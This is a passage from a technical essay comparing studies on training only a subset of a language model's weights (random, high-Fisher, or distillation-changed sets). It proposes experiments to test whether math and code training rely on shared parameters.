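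By the same rule, training a random 1% of the parameters in Zhang and colleagues' experiment would be roughly equivalent to stopping full training after 10 of its 1,000 updates, and training a random 5% would be roughly equivalent to stopping after 50. Researchers could test this with early checkpoints from the full runs. If full training had achieved much less than 74% of its eventual gain by update 50, the rule would be too simple.

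High-Fisher sets need less of an increase in learning rate than random sets do, because they contain many of the weights with the largest gradients. The two results are therefore compatible. The choice of weights matters a great deal at an ordinary learning rate, but random weights can apparently perform as well when trained at a much higher rate, at least on these tasks and in these small models.

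Zhang and colleagues did not try a higher learning rate, so their experiment does not show that random sets cannot learn. In the other study, training weights only in the first or last layer worked worse than training the same number spread throughout the model, which counts against the claim that performance depends mainly on how many weights are trained and hardly at all on which ones. Its full-training baseline may also have been weak, because 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001 is a short run. The paper lists no other rate for full training, although the rates for the random sets were tuned.

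Researchers could resolve the dispute with one experiment. Starting each run from the same checkpoint, they would train all the weights, a set with high Fisher information, and several random sets, each at learning rates from 0.0000005 to 0.001. Comparing the best result for each would show whether the choice of weights limits what a model can learn or only how fast it learns at a given rate.

### Why random sets might be enough

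*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* also offers a theory. Each update may change the model's answers only slightly, and according to the paper, only a few directions in weight space noticeably affect those answers. If each of these directions is spread over many weights, nearly any random set of weights contains part of every direction, and training can use those parts to approximate the full update.

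The evidence for "a few directions" is an effective rank of about 44 in a model with 490 million weights. The researchers calculated this rank from the gradients of 150 training steps, and 150 vectors can't span more than 150 directions, so the figure is low partly because they collected so few gradients.

Zhang and colleagues' measurements cast doubt on the assumption that directions are spread over many weights. If the assumption held, no weight could have vastly more Fisher information than the average. Yet in their starting model, the average per-token Fisher information is 22.19 millionths across all weights and only 4.48 millionths without the top 0.05%. That small group therefore holds about 80% of the total, roughly 1,600 times its proportional share. The two studies used different models, but both models are from the Qwen family and are similar in size.

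A few weights with very high Fisher information could support learning in both math and code. Zhang and colleagues found that 71 to 78% of the highest-Fisher weights were still in the top group later in training, so their importance isn't limited to the first step. If math and code both rely on these weights, restricted training would succeed across subjects even though the weights have no particular connection to reasoning. Measuring Fisher information on code, logic and ordinary conversation as well as on math would show whether the same weights rank highest each time.

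### Sets from distillation and from the starting model

Yu and colleagues included the random control that Mukherjee and colleagues left out. They ran on-policy distillation on a 1.5-billion-weight model, recorded which weights changed, and retrained those weights from the start. They did the same with a vision model that solves geometry problems. The scores below are each run's highest.

| Weights trained | Math competitions | Geometry |
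|---|---|---|
| All | 35.52 | 55.72 |
| Changed set from the full run | 35.10 | 54.24 |
| Random set of the same size | 32.92 | 52.30 |

Training the changed sets beat training the random ones by about 2 points in both models, but training the random sets still helped a good deal. In a separate evaluation that allowed longer answers, the 1.5-billion-weight model averaged about 26.8 on the same competitions before distillation. From that starting point, the random set would have achieved about 70% of the full improvement. Zhang and colleagues' random sets did far worse at 1% of the weights, but Yu and colleagues' sets were much larger, covering 33% of the weights in the distilled vision model, for example.

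The evidence favouring the changed sets over random ones is modest. Yu and colleagues drew only one random set per model, and they reported each run's peak score, which favours runs whose scores fluctuate. They also matched the random sets to the changed sets only in total number of weights, taking roughly the same share of every matrix. The changed sets contain unusually many small weights, so the comparison can't separate the effect of weight size from the effect of what the weights do.

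They also restricted distillation to the weights that a reinforcement learning run had changed. Training still worked, but generally less well than when it was restricted to the weights that a distillation run had changed. This experiment is the closest of the group to a test across subjects, because the weights were chosen using a different training run. But both runs used the same subject, either math or geometry, so the experiment shows that the weights can be reused with another training method but doesn't test whether they can be reused for another subject.

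Zhu and colleagues used the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning to choose which sets of weights to train. When they trained only small, non-principal weights, the run closely followed full training. Training only the principal weights gave the lowest accuracy and the most drift in the model's behaviour of any set they compared.

Choosing parameters by weight size and matrix structure uses no information about the task, so it gives the same set for a math run and a code run. If training only that set works for math, then code training that succeeds when restricted to the parameters the math run changed might only show that those parameters include many small weights. This is the strongest practical reason to use random sets with matching weight magnitudes as controls.

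This result also seems to conflict with the Fisher experiment. Both groups of weights are supposed to strongly influence the model's answers, yet principal weights were the worst to train and high-Fisher weights were the best. The two groups may contain different weights, which could be checked by counting the weights they share. Weight size could also have contributed, because bf16 rounding would slow the start of a run that trains only large weights.

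### Undoing or rebuilding part of an update

*Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* altered a finished model that had become worse at math during a later stage of training. Returning a selected 9.8% of its parameters to their values before that stage recovered 57.4% of the lost math accuracy. If that percentage applies to the 6.59-point drop after question-answering training, the recovery is about 3.8 points.

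Undoing every weight change would recover all of the loss, so the measured recovery should be compared with what undoing a random subset would achieve. If each change did damage independently, undoing a random 9.8% of them would recover about 9.8% of the loss. If the damage came from combinations of changes, the recovery could be about 19%, since only $0.902^2$, or 81%, of the pairs would remain intact. The actual recovery is three to six times as large as these estimates.

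Undoing the changes in a selection of heavily changed neurons would also reverse more than 9.8% of the total change, so a fair control would have to match the selection in both number of weights and total squared change. With such a control, the experiment would be good evidence that particular changes caused the damage. It would show that math depends on those weights and that training on a later subject disturbed them, but not that the two subjects use them for the same purpose, because unrelated skills can interfere with each other in the same weights.

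Yu and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the changes in each attention and feed-forward matrix, kept the strongest 1% of the resulting components, and scaled the result up to the size of the original change. The model rebuilt from this update scored 41.46% on AIME 2024, compared with 39.38% for the fully distilled model and 29.17% for the starting model. On AIME 2025, the three models scored 27.50%, 27.08% and 24.38%, respectively.

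These patterns of change generally alter weights across the whole matrix, including weights outside the changed set. The gains from distillation may therefore depend more on a few patterns than on which particular weights change. Math and code runs could share patterns even if their changed sets overlapped no more than expected by chance. They could also change the same weights without sharing any patterns.

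The same procedure reduced the AIME 2024 score of a model trained with supervised fine-tuning to 1.67%. Yu and colleagues see this as a difference between the two kinds of training. But the fine-tuning update was about 17 times as large relative to the model's weights, so removing most of its patterns and enlarging the rest could do much more damage for that reason alone. They did not apply the procedure to a reinforcement learning run.

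### A test across subjects

A decisive experiment would train a model on one subject while updating only the weights that training on another subject changed. It would start with full runs on math, code, logic and instruction following from the same checkpoint, with two seeds for each and the float32 weights saved. It would then repeat the code training with a new seed and new problems, once for each of several restricted sets of weights.

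Using the whole changed set would make the test too easy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, random sets with 5% of the weights already recovered 74% of the improvement, and a changed set often covers 30% or more. A better test would rank the float32 changes and keep the top 1% from each run. If a third of the math set also appeared in the code set, the two would share about 0.33% of the model's weights. With so few weights and an ordinary learning rate, the choice of weights should matter a great deal.

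The code run would then train each of these sets separately:

| Set | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Math set | Whether weights chosen by a math run can support code |
| Math-only part | Whether they can do so without the weights that code also changed |
| Shared part | Whether the overlap can support code by itself |
| Code-only part | Whether the overlap is better for code than the rest of the code set |
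| Instruction-following set | Whether any training run would have picked equally useful weights |
| Magnitude-matched random sets, one for each of the first three | How much weight size and matrix explain |

All the sets have to be the same size, so the larger ones would be cut down at random to match the smallest. Each matched random set would have the same number of weights from each matrix and magnitude bin as the set it matches, all from outside the math and code sets. The shared part needs its own matched set because its weights are probably smaller than those in the math-only part.

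A code run changed all the weights in the shared part, so this part should support code better than the math-only part even if math and code have nothing in common. Comparing the shared part with the code-only part avoids this bias, because a code run changed the weights in both. If the shared part supports code better than the code-only part, there is something useful about weights that both subjects change.

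The possible results for code would have different meanings:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The math set does no better than its matched random set | The overlap has no special function that this test can detect |
| The math and instruction-following sets do equally well, and both beat matched random sets | The starting model has weights that learn easily whatever the subject |
| The math set beats both its matched random set and the instruction-following set | Math runs select weights that are particularly useful for code, the best evidence for shared reasoning machinery |
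| The shared part works, but the math-only part does no better than its matched random set | The math set helps only through weights that code would have changed anyway |
| The shared and code-only parts do equally well | Being changed by math adds nothing to a weight's value for code |
| The math set does worse than its matched random set | Math selects weights that are unusually poor for learning code |

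The third result would be even stronger with one more control, a set of the parameters with the highest Fisher information on neutral prompts. If that set did as well as the math set, the parameters' general sensitivity could explain the math set's success.

The learning rate could affect the result here, as in the dispute over random sets. The main comparison should use the same ordinary rate for every set, and a second should use the best rate for each. If the math set does better only at the ordinary rate, its weights learn code quickly, but other weights could learn it too. Counting the updates each run needs to reach a fixed score would measure this difference in speed directly.

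For logic, the same procedure would train the model on puzzles while updating only one set of parameters at a time: the math set, the part of it that the logic run did not change, the part that both runs changed, and matched random sets. The procedure should then be repeated with the code set. If the model learned logic well with both the math and code sets but poorly with the instruction-following set, that would suggest that all three reasoning subjects share some mechanisms. If it learned well only with the math set, the link might be specific to math and logic. As in the overlap comparison, the puzzles must be hard enough that the full run doesn't reach nearly 100%, and the starting model should already know the answer format.

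With four seeds, each subject would need 36 restricted and full runs, or 40 with the Fisher control. Zhang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment involved 64 runs of a 1.7-billion-weight model, so this many runs is realistic for a small model. Freezing weights would not save much compute, because the model still has to generate all its answers. Tuning the learning rate for each set would multiply the compute needed, so it may be sensible to tune with one seed first.

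If training only the shared parameters succeeds, that would show they are sufficient for learning code. To test whether they are also necessary, a separate run could freeze them and train everything else. If training any of many different small sets of parameters is enough to learn the same task, as *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* claims, freezing the shared ones should barely reduce performance. A much larger drop than from freezing a magnitude-matched random set would be much stronger evidence that code training depends on the shared parameters.

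Before doing any of this, an analyst could try a version that needs no further training, using two finished runs from the same checkpoint. The analyst would add part of the code run's changes to each of two copies of the starting model and test both on code. One copy would get only the changes at the shared positions, and the other would get the changes at an equal number of code-only positions with the same total squared change. But the code run learned all its changes together, and some may not work without the others, so if both copies scored poorly, the test wouldn't show whether the shared parameters matter.
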